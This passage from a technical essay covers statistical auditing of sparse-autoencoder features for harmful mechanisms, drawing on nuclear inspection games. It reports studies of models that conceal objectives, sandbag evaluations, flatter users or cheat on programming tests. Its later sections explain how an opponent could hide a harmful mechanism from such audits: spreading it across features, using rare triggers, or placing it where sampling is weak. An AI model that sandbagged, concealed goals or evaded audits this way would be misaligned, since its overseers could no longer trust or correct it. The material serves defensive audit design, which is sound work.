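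An auditor who runs these trials will want to stop once the answer is clear. With an ordinary confidence interval, this would raise the error rate, as repeatedly extending the sample of features does. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) adapts methods that avoid this problem to experiments that change a network's internal activity. The auditor first defines the quantity to measure, which is the average of a score between 0 and 1 over a stated population of inputs and interventions. For the refund feature, this is the share of harmful trials.

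If the auditor fixes the number of trials in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of ±0.05 at 95% confidence after 738 trials. To look after every trial, the auditor can use a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals, one for each trial, that all contain the true value with at least 95% probability. A simple version gives the nth interval an error probability of

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

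These probabilities add up to δ over all n, so the chance that any interval is wrong is at most δ. The margin after n trials is √(ln(2/δₙ) / (2n)), which falls to 0.05 after about 4,170 trials. With this method, being able to stop at any time makes the test more than five times as long.

Betting provides a more efficient method. Suppose the auditor wants to reject the hypothesis that at least 10% of trials are harmful. The auditor starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and bets against the hypothesis on each trial. A harmless trial multiplies the capital by 1.05, and a harmful one multiplies it by 0.55. If exactly 10% of trials are harmful, the average multiplier is

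0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1

so the bet is fair. If the true rate is higher, the auditor loses on average. A gambler whose bets are at best fair has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever multiplying the starting capital by 20, a result known as Ville's inequality. The auditor can therefore check the capital after every trial and reject the hypothesis once it reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of error. Statisticians call this capital an e-value.

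In this example, the capital reaches 20 after 62 harmless trials in a row, and each harmful trial adds about 12 to the number required. If the auditor bet everything each time, 29 harmless trials would be enough, but one harmful trial would reduce the capital to zero, after which the test could never succeed. Asiaee adjusts the size of the bets as results come in. In experiments on digit-recognition networks and circuits in GPT-2 small, betting reduced the number of trials by a factor of 10 to 30 compared with the simple confidence sequence.

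The auditor can also test suspicious prompts more often without changing the claim. Asiaee draws some trials from the original population and others from wherever failures seem likely, then corrects for the difference with Horvitz-Thompson weights. If half the trials come from the original population, no weight exceeds 2, which keeps the estimate from depending too heavily on a few results.

All these methods concern an average over the stated population. If that population consists of ordinary questions about refunds, 62 harmless trials provide no evidence about a prompt containing a rare trigger phrase. Even within the population, a feature that deceives users in 1% of trials would probably pass.

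### False discoveries and missed harmful features

Researchers who test many features at once usually try to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of the reported features that are false positives. Khera (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, does this with e-values. Each feature's e-value comes from paired runs of the model with and without the feature, so it measures evidence that the behaviour depends on the feature. A procedure called e-BH then ranks the features and accepts the top k if the kth e-value is at least

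N / (k·α)

where N is the number of candidates and α is the permitted false discovery rate. With 89 candidates and α = 5%, accepting six features requires each to have an e-value of at least 297.

Khera applied this to GPT-2 small on sentences such as "Anna and Tom were at the park, and Tom threw the ball to", where the model should continue with "Anna". The procedure confirmed six of the 89 candidate features. Five of the six have published interpretations that fit the task. A rival method called knockoffs confirmed none.

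Knockoffs are artificial decoys, one for each real feature, that have the same correlations with the other features but add no information about the outcome. The researcher trains a classifier to predict the outcome from the real features and decoys together. A useless feature should contribute more to the prediction than its decoy about as often as it contributes less, so the number of decoys that contribute more by a given margin indicates how many real features did so by luck. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) used this method to find features of a small Pythia model that predict whether a film review is positive. With a permitted false discovery rate of 10%, the method selected 129 of 512 features.

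These results don't conflict, because Enkhbayar looked for features whose activity helps predict a label, while Khera looked for features that the model needs for a behaviour. The knockoffs in both studies also relied on a Gaussian approximation of feature activity, which probably fits features that are usually zero poorly. This may be why the method found nothing in Khera's data.

Controlling false discoveries does not limit how many harmful features are missed, which is the more serious limitation for a safety audit. A procedure that never flags anything has a false discovery rate of zero. Enkhbayar treats the 383 unselected features as noise or spurious correlations, but the method does not guarantee that they are, and some may have had effects too weak to detect. The study also considered only the 512 most active of the dictionary's 32,768 features, which would exclude most features with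 rare triggers.

An auditor instead needs to presume each feature harmful until the evidence rules that out, as the betting test for the refund feature does. A feature that meets the 10% criterion for harm has at most a 5% chance of passing the test, so the detection rate is at least 95% for harm that occurs on the tested prompts, provided the judge recognises it. A lower detection rate would loosen the bound on K.

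### What each check costs

Writing an explanation costs less than testing it. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) reports a writing cost of about $0.0002 per feature with GPT-4o mini and up to $0.0035 with GPT-4o, and the lower figure matches an estimate by Paulo and colleagues. At Paulo and colleagues' prices, testing the explanation with both detection and fuzzing adds about $0.013 per feature with Llama 3.1 70B and $0.12 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Older tests, in which a language model predicts the feature's activity token by token, are over ten times as expensive. Weng and colleagues cut the cost of a similar test by 55% by predicting activity for segments of text instead of single tokens.

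Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured an average of $0.006 and 176 seconds per feature for their revision agent with GPT-4o mini. They project $0.12 per feature with GPT-5.4, the most expensive model they considered. But their projection for GPT-4o mini is only about a third of the cost they measured, so $0.41 may be more realistic for GPT-5.4.

Liu and colleagues' agent, which also changes the feature and explains the effect, used about 760,000 tokens per feature. That costs at least $0.76 to $7.60 at the input prices Marin-Llobet and Ferrando list for GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 ($1 to $10 per million tokens). A general-purpose coding agent with no spending limit used 13.3 million tokens per feature and explained the effects on output less well.

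The betting test needs at least 62 trials per feature. If we assume that generating and judging each pair of answers costs two cents, testing one feature costs at least $1.24.

Full circuit analysis still takes human time. Anthropic reported in 2025 that understanding the circuits for a single prompt of tens of words took a few hours. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando estimate that an earlier manual analysis of how a small model closes quotation marks took about one researcher-day. The table uses an assumed figure of one day per feature at $1,000 a day, but a feature that takes part in many circuits could require much more time.

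| Check | Cost per feature | 3,000 sampled features | All 2,000,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | $0.0002–0.0035 | $0.60–11 | $400–7,000 |
| Explanation with detection and fuzzing | $0.013–0.12 | $38–350 | $26,000–230,000 |
| Explanation revised by an agent | $0.006–0.41 | $18–1,200 | $12,000–810,000 |
| Agent that also tests effects on output | $0.76–7.60 | $2,300–23,000 | $1.5–15 million |
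| 62 paired trials for harm | $1.24 | $3,700 | $2.5 million |
| Manual circuit analysis | $1,000 | $3 million | $2 billion |

Money is therefore no longer the main reason to sample when the check consists only of explanations. A large developer could even afford automated tests of output effects for the whole dictionary. A single pass through Liu and colleagues' pipeline takes 8 to 10 minutes, so one machine would need about 34 years to test 2,000,000 features, but the developer could run many passes in parallel. Manual circuit analysis is harder to scale up because it requires more researchers. At 220 working days a year, it would take about 14 researcher-years for the sample and 9,000 for the dictionary.

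Automation is beginning to reduce this work. Researchers who trace circuits already use gradients to avoid many slow interventions, as *ADAG* (2026) notes, but they must still group related features by hand to understand an attribution graph. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave this task to a language model. On questions that depend on an unstated intermediate fact, like the state in the question about Kobe Bryant's team, the language model found a group for that fact in 97 of 100 prompts. Patel and colleagues also annotated 1,000 graphs automatically and had a language model flag the interesting ones for people to review. This makes circuits faster to read, but an auditor would still need interventions to confirm that the model uses them.

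With a fixed budget, a deeper check means a smaller sample. For $26,000, an auditor could explain and score every feature in the dictionary, test the output effects of about 3,400 features at the higher token price, or pay for 26 manual circuit analyses. If all 3,400 features proved harmless, the upper bound on harmful features in the dictionary would be about 1,750, compared with about 218,000 if all 26 circuits proved harmless. Manual analysis is therefore best kept for the few features that cheaper tests leave in doubt.

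## Correcting for harmful features the check misses

The bound of 1,994 harmful features assumes that the auditor recognises every harmful feature in the sample. Financial auditors distinguish the risk that such an assumption is wrong from the risk that comes from sampling. XRB's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 530, Audit Sampling* (2026), New Zealand's edition of the international standard ISA 530, defines sampling risk as the risk that a conclusion based on a sample differs from the one the auditor would reach by applying the same procedure to every item. Non-sampling risk is the risk of a wrong conclusion for any other reason, such as an unsuitable procedure or a failure to recognise an error.

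An auditor who checked all 2,000,000 features would have no sampling risk, but would still miss a fifth of the harmful ones if the check had a 20% miss rate. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* notes the same limit in animal health, where proving with certainty that a population is free from an infection would require testing every individual with a perfect test.

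XRB requires auditors to count any item they can't test as an error, just as some election auditors treat missing ballots as evidence against the winner. If nobody could find activating inputs for 1% of the 3,000 sampled features, 30 features would count as harmful under the same rule, and the upper bound on harmful features would rise to about 27,000.

### The corrected bound

Let s be the detection rate, the probability that the check flags a feature that is in fact harmful. A random draw produces a correct flag only if the feature is harmful and the check recognises it, which has probability p·s. Leaving false alarms aside for now, the bound after a clean sample comes from

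(1 − p·s)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/(n·s)

With a detection rate of 80%, the bound in the running example rises from 0.1% to 0.125%, or about 2,500 features. The 3,000 imperfect checks give the same bound as 2,400 perfect ones. If some harmful features are easier to recognise than others, s is the average detection rate over all the harmful features in the dictionary.

Veterinary researchers use a version for samples drawn without replacement, which *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals* credits to Cameron and Baldock. If a test never raises false alarms, their formula reduces to

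P(no flags) = Σ P(X = y) · (1 − s)^y

where P(X = y) is the hypergeometric probability of drawing y infected animals, or here y harmful features. For a sample as small as 3,000 out of 2,000,000, the result is almost the same.

If the detection rate is unknown, there is no bound. A check with a detection rate of zero would give a clean sample even if every feature in the dictionary were harmful, and drawing more features would not change that. The betting test's detection rate of at least 95% on the tested prompts would raise the bound only to about 2,100, but the rate could be close to zero for harm with a rare trigger. The auditor therefore has to measure the detection rate on features known to be harmful.

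### Measuring the detection rate with planted features

One way to get such features is to plant them. A separate team trains known harmful mechanisms into copies of the model, identifies the dictionary entries that represent them, and mixes those entries with ordinary ones. The auditors then check the whole set without knowing which features the team planted.

Suppose the auditors find 40 of 50 planted features. The true detection rate could be below 80%, because they may have been lucky with these 50. To allow for this, they can set a lower limit on the detection rate and an upper limit on the flaggable share of the dictionary, each with at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong. The chance that either is wrong is then at most 5%. If the detection rate were 66%, they would have only a 2.5% chance of finding 40 or more, so 66% is the lower limit. A clean sample of 3,000 gives an upper limit of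 3.69/3,000, or 0.123%, on the flaggable share. Dividing this by 0.66 gives a harmful share of at most about 0.19%, or 3,700 features.

An equal split is simple, but allowing 4% for the sample and 1% for the detection rate would lower the bound to about 3,400, provided the auditor chose this split in advance. The table uses the equal split and shows how the bound depends on the planted features.

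| Planted features found | Detection rate is at least | Harmful features could number up to |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of 50 | 0.93 | 2,600 |
| 400 of 500 | 0.76 | 3,200 |
| 40 of 50 | 0.66 | 3,700 |
| 25 of 50 | 0.36 | 6,900 |
| 5 of 50 | 0.03 | 74,000 |
| 0 of 50 | 0 | no bound |

Even a mediocre check gives a usable bound, and planting ten times as many features improves the bound only modestly. The bound becomes very loose only when the auditors miss nearly all the harmful features.

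A planted feature that doesn't work should not count as a miss. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, when they borrowed test models from another team. They first screened the models for how clearly each showed its planted behaviour, then tested their method on seven. If none of the ten features that the auditors missed had worked, the auditors would have found all 40 working features, and the bound would fall to about 2,700. The planting team has to test whether the features work before it sees the auditors' answers, because otherwise it could excuse every miss by saying the feature didn't work.

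### Auditing games

Researchers have so far planted faults mostly to test audits of whole models. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden fault, and another team tries to find it without being told what it is.

Marks and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit the preferences of reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective. Sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques in the game, and according to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), inspecting active features helped teams identify the objective.

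Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes an AI agent that played the same game with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools. Single runs of the agent succeeded 13% of the time. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to winning. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so the success rate may not carry over to other models. A second agent, which holds many probing conversations with a model, uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours. With only ten cases, that result shows at 97.5% confidence only that the detection rate is at least 35%.

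Auditors did much worse against opponents who were trying to mislead them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could spot models that sandbag, meaning that they hide their abilities during evaluations. The auditors received five models, two of which were sandbagging. After 160 person-hours they had classified only one correctly. They had missed one sandbagger and flagged all three benign models. They were then allowed to train the models, and after another 80 person-hours they had two right. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, did better than studying transcripts but also raised false alarms. The researchers tried sparse autoencoders only after the game, when they knew the answers, and saw some promise but no strong evidence that these would have changed the outcome. Taylor and colleagues warn that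 one team of auditors and ten models, five of them from a practice game, are too few to estimate detection rates.

AuditBench is large enough to compare tools for finding hidden behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues gave versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. They used two methods to instil each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, which made 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The best tool, which had another model write varied openings for the investigated model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

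Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall, though they helped in some cases. In one set of models that opposed AI regulation, they raised the agent's success from 1 to 8 runs out of 16. In models that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. This is an example of non-sampling risk, because the agent saw the relevant features but failed to recognise what they meant.

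None of these games measures the detection rate that the corrected bound needs, because their auditors chose where to look and judged whole models, while a sampling auditor must judge whichever features are drawn. But the games show how much detection varies with the fault. AuditBench's chat-only agent found models' concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but their habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. If a feature check had the same two rates, a clean sample would limit harmful features of the first kind to about 2,100 and of the second kind to about 7,500. The average detection rate over planted features is therefore safe to use only if natural faults come in a similar mix. An auditor who doesn't know the mix should use the lowest rate among the planted kinds.

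### How well planted faults represent natural ones

A detection rate measured on planted features is also too high if planting leaves traces that natural faults lack. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by fine-tuning, or further training a finished model on a narrow set of examples. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 such models and found clear traces of the fine-tuning in how their activations differed from those of the original models.

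Szablewski and colleagues measured how much the method of planting a quirk in a model affects whether tools can identify it. They trained small models to each have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and matched the strength of each quirk across seven training methods. They tried to identify the quirks with several tools, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating the outputs of another model with the quirk. Sparse autoencoders gave so little usable signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

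If natural harmful features were harder to detect than planted ones by the same factor of 2.5, the bound of 3,700 would become about 9,300. But natural features could also be easier to detect. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted demographic biases in medical models and audited 163 of them. They treated a test model as more realistic if it kept more of the original model's abilities and style. A tool that translates activations into words detected more of the racial bias in models that kept more medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). It detected less of the gender bias in models that kept more of their chat quality (a correlation of −0.40), so no single correction factor would suit both biases.

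The most direct evidence on natural behaviour is discouraging. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected unexpected behaviours from models' responses to real users' prompts and edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, a model misstated the range of a random-number function because the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", and renaming them almost eliminated the error. The researchers then asked a strong language model to predict which edits would change a behaviour. Neither sparse autoencoders nor two other interpretability tools improved its predictions.

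One of those tools was the natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. According to Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal of interpretability research, it helped agents find the cause of the planted misalignment from the game by Marks and colleagues. Karvonen and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. A planted quirk often shows up in the activations as a concept that is absent from the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, and the tools seldom identify it as the cause. Only 0.6% of the relevant natural-language descriptions stated the causal link.

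This result may be too pessimistic for a feature audit, because an auditor can remove or amplify a feature and see what happens. The predictor could read activations but not change them, since changing them would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict.

Auditors could also calibrate a check on known natural faults. Kane and colleagues did this for a method that trains a small part of a model on examples of a suspected behaviour and measures how readily it learns. Earlier research had found that a Qwen model sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. For this behaviour, training 5% of the adjustable parameters produced 64% of the effect of training them all, compared with none of the effect for two behaviours that the earlier research had looked for and not found. Known natural faults avoid the artefacts of planted ones, but they are probably easier to detect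 than undiscovered ones. The detection rate could be lower still for harmful features designed to pass the check.

### False alarms

A check with a false alarm rate of 1% would flag about 30 of the 3,000 sampled features even if the dictionary contained no harmful ones. The auditor can investigate each flagged feature more deeply and count the sample as clean if all 30 turn out to be harmless. At $1,000 each, these investigations would cost $30,000, about eight times as much as the 3,000 original checks with paired trials.

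The follow-up can also dismiss harmful features by mistake. If the first check flags 80% of harmful features and the follow-up confirms 90% of those, the overall detection rate is 72%. To measure this overall rate, planted features should go through both stages.

When follow-ups are too expensive, the auditor can correct the count statistically. If f is the false alarm rate, the expected share of features that the check flags is

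r = p·s + (1 − p)·f

Solving for p gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

p̂ = (r − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the check flags 36 of the 3,000 features, so r is 1.2%. With a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 1%, the estimate is 0.25%, or about 5,100 harmful features. If the false alarm rate were 1.2%, the estimate would be zero, and if it were 0.8%, the estimate would be about 10,100. When harmful features are this rare, a small error in the false alarm rate changes the estimate a lot, so an auditor would need to test many thousands of known harmless features to measure that rate precisely enough.

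The estimate can also be negative, as it would be here with 27 flags. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* adds that the formula fails completely when s equals f, because the check is then as likely to flag a harmless feature as a harmful one. The sandbagging auditors did even worse on their first attempt, flagging one of the two sandbaggers and all three benign models.

A safety audit needs an upper bound as well as an estimate. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the interval Rogan and Gladen proposed performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. The exact alternatives it considers treat s and f as known. With s at 80% and f at 1%, an auditor who saw exactly 30 flags and followed up none of them could claim only that at most 0.45% of features, or about 9,000, are harmful. If the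 auditor followed up all 30 and found none harmful, the bound would fall to about 2,500.

*Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes how to turn such a calculation into a rule fixed before sampling. The tester sets a maximum number of positive results, and the claim about the population holds only if the count does not exceed it.

### More features or deeper checks

If each check costs c, a fixed budget of B pays for B/c checks, and the corrected bound becomes

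p ≈ 3c / (B·s)

The best check is therefore the one with the highest detection rate per dollar, s/c. For example, a $1 check that detects half of harmful features beats a $5 check that detects 95%. Spending $15,000 on the $1 check would bound the harmful share at 0.04%, compared with 0.105% for the $5 check. By this measure, a perfect manual analysis at $1,000 per feature is worthwhile only if the $1.24 set of paired trials detects less than about 0.12% of harmful features. Such a low detection rate is implausible for ordinary faults but quite possible for faults with rare triggers.

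The cost of a check should include the follow-ups it causes. If a follow-up costs d, the quantity to maximise is

s / (c + f·d)

Paired trials cost $1.24 per feature, but a 1% false alarm rate with $1,000 follow-ups raises that to $11.24. Suppose a stricter threshold for raising a flag cut the false alarm rate to 0.1% but also cut the detection rate from 80% to 50%. The cost per feature would fall to $2.24, and the same $33,700 would pay for about 15,000 features instead of 3,000. If every flag proved false, the bound would drop from 2,500 to about 800. A less sensitive check can therefore give a much stronger guarantee, as long as it keeps some chance of detecting every kind of harm.

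An auditor on a fixed budget usually does better to check new features than to repeat the check on the same ones. Even if the two results are independent, a second run raises a detection rate of 80% only to 96%, while spending the same money on new features doubles the sample. Repeats become more attractive once the auditor has checked the whole dictionary and no new features remain. If a check with a 50% detection rate flagged nothing among all 2,000,000 features and its misses were independent, the auditor could conclude with about 97% confidence that at most four features are harmful, because the check would miss five harmful features only 3% of the time.

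But misses are rarely independent. If a check misses a fifth of harmful features because its prompts don't contain their triggers, running it again with the same prompts will miss the same fifth. Anthropic ran many copies of its investigator agent in parallel and had another process combine their findings, which raised the success rate from 13% to 42%. If the runs were independent, just four would include at least one success 43% of the time. Shared errors may explain part of this shortfall, since the agents tended to fixate on early hypotheses, but correct answers may also have been lost when the findings were combined.

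Running a different check is more likely than repeating the first one to find what it missed. In AuditBench, the chat-only agent found opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs on one set of models, so repeating that check would have achieved little. An agent with activation oracles found it in 14 of 16.

The second checker should also work without seeing the first one's verdict. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) tested an AI auditor that reviewed the work of a chain of other agents. The auditor blamed an agent in 62.6% of the defect-free cases in which an earlier agent had raised a false alarm, but in only 40.4% of the cases with a real defect. When no earlier agent had raised an alarm, the auditor almost never raised one, so it would have added little to the detection rate.

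## Features hidden on purpose

A detection rate measured on planted features applies only to the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant. A person who wanted to get a harmful feature past the audit would choose another kind and put it where the auditor is least likely to look. This person could be a dishonest developer, a rogue employee or an outsider who tampered with the training data.

Game theorists call this situation an inspection game. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes an inspector who verifies that an inspectee is meeting an obligation. The inspectee may want to violate it and plans the violation strategically. The auditor therefore needs a method that works reasonably well against the opponent's best response.

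### Why uniform sampling gives the best guarantee

In the simplest version of the game, the opponent hides one harmful feature among N features, and the auditor checks n of them without error. The opponent knows the auditor's method but not which features the auditor will pick.

Let πᵢ be the probability that the method picks feature i. Every possible sample contains exactly n features, so the probabilities add up to n:

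π₁ + π₂ + … + π_N = n

If every πᵢ were greater than n/N, the sum would be greater than n. At least one feature must therefore have a probability of n/N or less, and the opponent can hide the harmful feature there. No method can guarantee a better chance of detection than n/N. Uniform random sampling guarantees exactly n/N, because it gives every feature that probability.

The opponent also can't do better than picking the hiding place at random. Whichever n of the N features the auditor then checks, they will include the hidden one with probability n/N. With 3,000 checks and 2,000,000 features, that is 0.15%.

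The same reasoning applies to several hidden features. If the opponent hides k features at random, every sample of n features has the same chance of including at least one of them. A uniform sample has that chance wherever the features are, so the detection chances calculated earlier still hold. But the opponent now chooses k and will hide as few features as the plan allows.

Methods that favour important features give a weaker guarantee than uniform sampling. If the auditor samples in proportion to 1/rank, an opponent can use the last-ranked feature, which has a 0.01% chance of selection. If the auditor always inspects the top 3,000, an opponent can use any other feature without it being inspected. Making half of the draws uniform keeps every feature's chance of selection at 0.075% or more.

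Avenhaus and colleagues describe the ideal inspection scheme as one that induces legal behaviour, and a small chance of detection can do this if the penalty is large enough. An opponent who gains G by escaping and loses L by getting caught expects to lose overall only if

L > G · (1 − p)/p

where p is the chance of detection. At 0.15%, the loss has to be at least 666 times the gain. That might deter a company that would lose its whole business over a minor deception. It would not deter a saboteur who expects to remain anonymous.

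### When some features could do more harm

Uniform sampling is best when all hiding places are equally useful to the opponent. Suppose instead that feature i would cause harm hᵢ if the auditor missed it. The opponent can then expect to cause harm of hᵢ·(1 − πᵢ) by using that feature, and the auditor wants to make the largest of these values as small as possible. The solution is to choose a level v and set

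πᵢ = 1 − v/hᵢ if hᵢ is greater than v, and πᵢ = 0 otherwise

with v chosen so that the probabilities add up to n. Every feature that the auditor might check then has the same expected harm, v. Reducing it for one feature would take checks away from another, whose expected harm would rise above v.

Suppose 1,000 of the 2,000,000 features could each cause 100 units of harm and the rest could each cause one. If the auditor checks a uniform random sample of 3,000, the opponent can use one of the dangerous features and expect to cause 99.85 units. The auditor does best by checking each dangerous feature with a probability of 99% and each of the others with a probability of 0.1%, which lowers the most harm the opponent can expect to cause to about one unit. If there were 10,000 dangerous features, the auditor should use all 3,000 checks on them. Each would have a 30% chance of being checked, and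 the opponent could expect to cause 70 units.

This improvement depends on ceilings that the opponent can't secretly exceed. If the opponent could hide 100 units of harm in a feature rated at one, the expected harm in the first example would rise to 99.9 units. That is barely more than the 99.85 units under uniform sampling, so an auditor worried about a single hidden feature loses little by trusting the ratings. The auditor loses more if they also want a limit on the number of harmful features, which uniform sampling provides more efficiently.

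### How nuclear inspectors choose their samples

Researchers have studied inspection games since the arms-control debates of the 1960s (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002, *Inspection games*). The most developed application is nuclear safeguards, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. A facility's operator declares a list of items, such as fuel assemblies, and inspectors measure a random sample of them.

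The sample size depends on how much material an evader would need. According to *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a training course from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the agency aims to detect the loss of one "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one nuclear explosive. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel for power reactors, it is the amount containing 75 kg of uranium-235.

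The agency's statistical manual, IAEA (1982), gives the sample size as

n = N · (1 − β^(x/M))

where M is the amount the evader needs, x is the amount in each item and β is the acceptable probability of missing the diversion. The evader has to empty M/x items, so this is the earlier formula for catching at least one of k harmful features, with k = M/x.

In Geist's example, a power station has 100 fuel assemblies that contain 5.2 kg of uranium-235 each. An evader would have to replace 15 of them with dummies to obtain 75 kg. The agency requires a 50% chance of detection for this material, so inspectors need to measure only five assemblies. The agency requires a 90% chance for plutonium and highly enriched uranium.

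The IAEA manual shows that an evader is no less likely to be caught if they take a little from each of several groups of items. If the evader takes Mₖ of the total M from group k, inspectors miss the loss in that group with probability β^(Mₖ/M). Multiplying these probabilities adds the exponents, which sum to 1, so the overall chance of a miss is still β. In one example, the evader takes 1,500 kg of uranium from five groups at a fuel factory. Inspectors would have a 30% chance of missing the loss in each of the two largest groups, but only a 4.4% chance of missing it in all five.

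The share of items to inspect rises roughly in proportion to the material in each item. At the fuel factory, the formula gives a sample of 470 of the 12,000 items that hold 20 kg each, but only 3 of the 2,770 items that hold 0.43 kg. The manual also treats sampling as a game, which gives almost the same sample sizes, 479 and 3. Real items in a group vary, but the agency's methods assume that they all hold the same amount of material, as Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017) point out in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans*.

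A feature auditor could use this approach if harmful behaviour also required a known minimum number of features. Physics sets the minimum amount of plutonium in a bomb, but researchers know of no comparable minimum for deception in a neural network. If one feature is enough, the auditor still has to check 95% of the dictionary.

### Combining quick and precise checks

An evader can also remove a little material from each of many items, and quick instruments may miss such small losses. Inspectors therefore use several instruments on the same group of items. In Geist's example of 200 items of 5 kg each, a 50% chance of detection requires six quick measurements for items that are mostly empty, three for partial losses and one laboratory analysis for very small losses.

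Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019) work out a larger case in *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds*. A pond holds 2,500 used fuel assemblies, each with 96 fuel pins and 2 kg of plutonium. An evader who needs 8 kg could take all the pins from four assemblies, one pin from each of 384 assemblies, or something in between. The table shows the plan that gives inspectors a 90% chance of detection with as few of the slowest measurements as possible.

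| Instrument | Time per assembly | Smallest loss it detects | Assemblies measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-held viewer for the fuel's glow | 3 seconds | All 96 pins | 172 |
| Digital camera for the fuel's glow | 1 minute | 29 pins | 543 |
| Gamma-ray scanner | 7 minutes | 1 pin | 379 |

The plan covers the evader's best option against each instrument. An evader who takes 28 pins from each assembly avoids detection by the viewer and the camera but must tamper with 14 assemblies, and 379 scans have a 90% chance of including at least one of them. Taking 95 pins from each reduces the number of assemblies to five, but the camera can also detect this, so 922 measurements could reveal the tampering. Emptying each assembly completely reduces the number to four, but all 1,094 measurements could then reveal the tampering. The measurements would take an experienced inspector about 53 hours, which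 Krieger and colleagues consider unrealistic.

Quick measurements can't replace slow ones. Krieger and colleagues consider taking 20 gamma-ray scans in a similar pond of 2,000 assemblies and checking every other assembly with the viewer. The chance of detection is only about 3%, because the evader can leave one pin in each assembly.

The check with the highest average detection rate per dollar is best for accidental faults, but an opponent will choose a fault that the check misses. An auditor could explain every feature cheaply, test the output effects of a random sample, and reserve some manual circuit analyses for randomly chosen features that look harmless. Without those random analyses, an opponent would only need to fool the cheaper tests.

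### How a hidden mechanism can escape

The 0.15% guarantee assumes that the harmful mechanism is one entry in the dictionary and that the check recognises it. An opponent can try to make either assumption false.

Random sampling can't select a mechanism that is missing from the feature dictionary. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem with material that the operator never declared. They wipe equipment and buildings with clean cotton cloths and analyse the cloths for traces of nuclear material (IAEA, 2022). This can reveal undeclared activities because it doesn't depend on the operator's list. A feature auditor would similarly need to directly test the part of the network's activity that the dictionary doesn't explain.

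An opponent could also spread a mechanism over many entries, as an evader might take one pin from each of 384 assemblies. If the mechanism has 384 parts, a sample of 3,000 has a 44% chance of including at least one, but each part may have too small an effect for the check to flag. If the check flags 95% of harmful features that are in one piece, spreading helps the opponent only if the check flags fewer than about one part in 400. A fixed threshold could easily have this result, because every part might fall below it. None of the 384 entries would then meet the criterion for harm, and the auditor's bound on the number of harmful features would still be true even though the model was dangerous.

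Lastly, the auditor may draw the harmful feature and judge it benign. Krieger and colleagues leave out the nuclear equivalent, in which the evader replaces the missing pins with dummies that give a similar signal. In a feature audit, the mechanism might do harm only in response to a trigger that the auditor's prompts don't contain, and otherwise do something useful. The detection rate could then be close to zero, and sampling more features would not help.

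### Theoretical limits and positive results

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) reports that cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that in some models an opponent can plant behaviour that no efficient auditor can detect, even with full access to the model. No feature audit can therefore promise to catch every opponent.

This result concerns what a skilled opponent could do on purpose. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the cryptographic worst case in their work. They find it much more plausible that a trained model would be obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers already struggle to reverse-engineer ordinary networks. An auditor can give the impossibility results less weight only if the concern is accidental faults rather than sabotage.

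Defence is also possible in some restricted settings. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors, changes that make a model behave differently on inputs containing a secret trigger. In their game, an attacker chooses a function to represent the model. The attacker then receives a randomly chosen trigger and must change the function's output on that trigger while changing it on at most a small share ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

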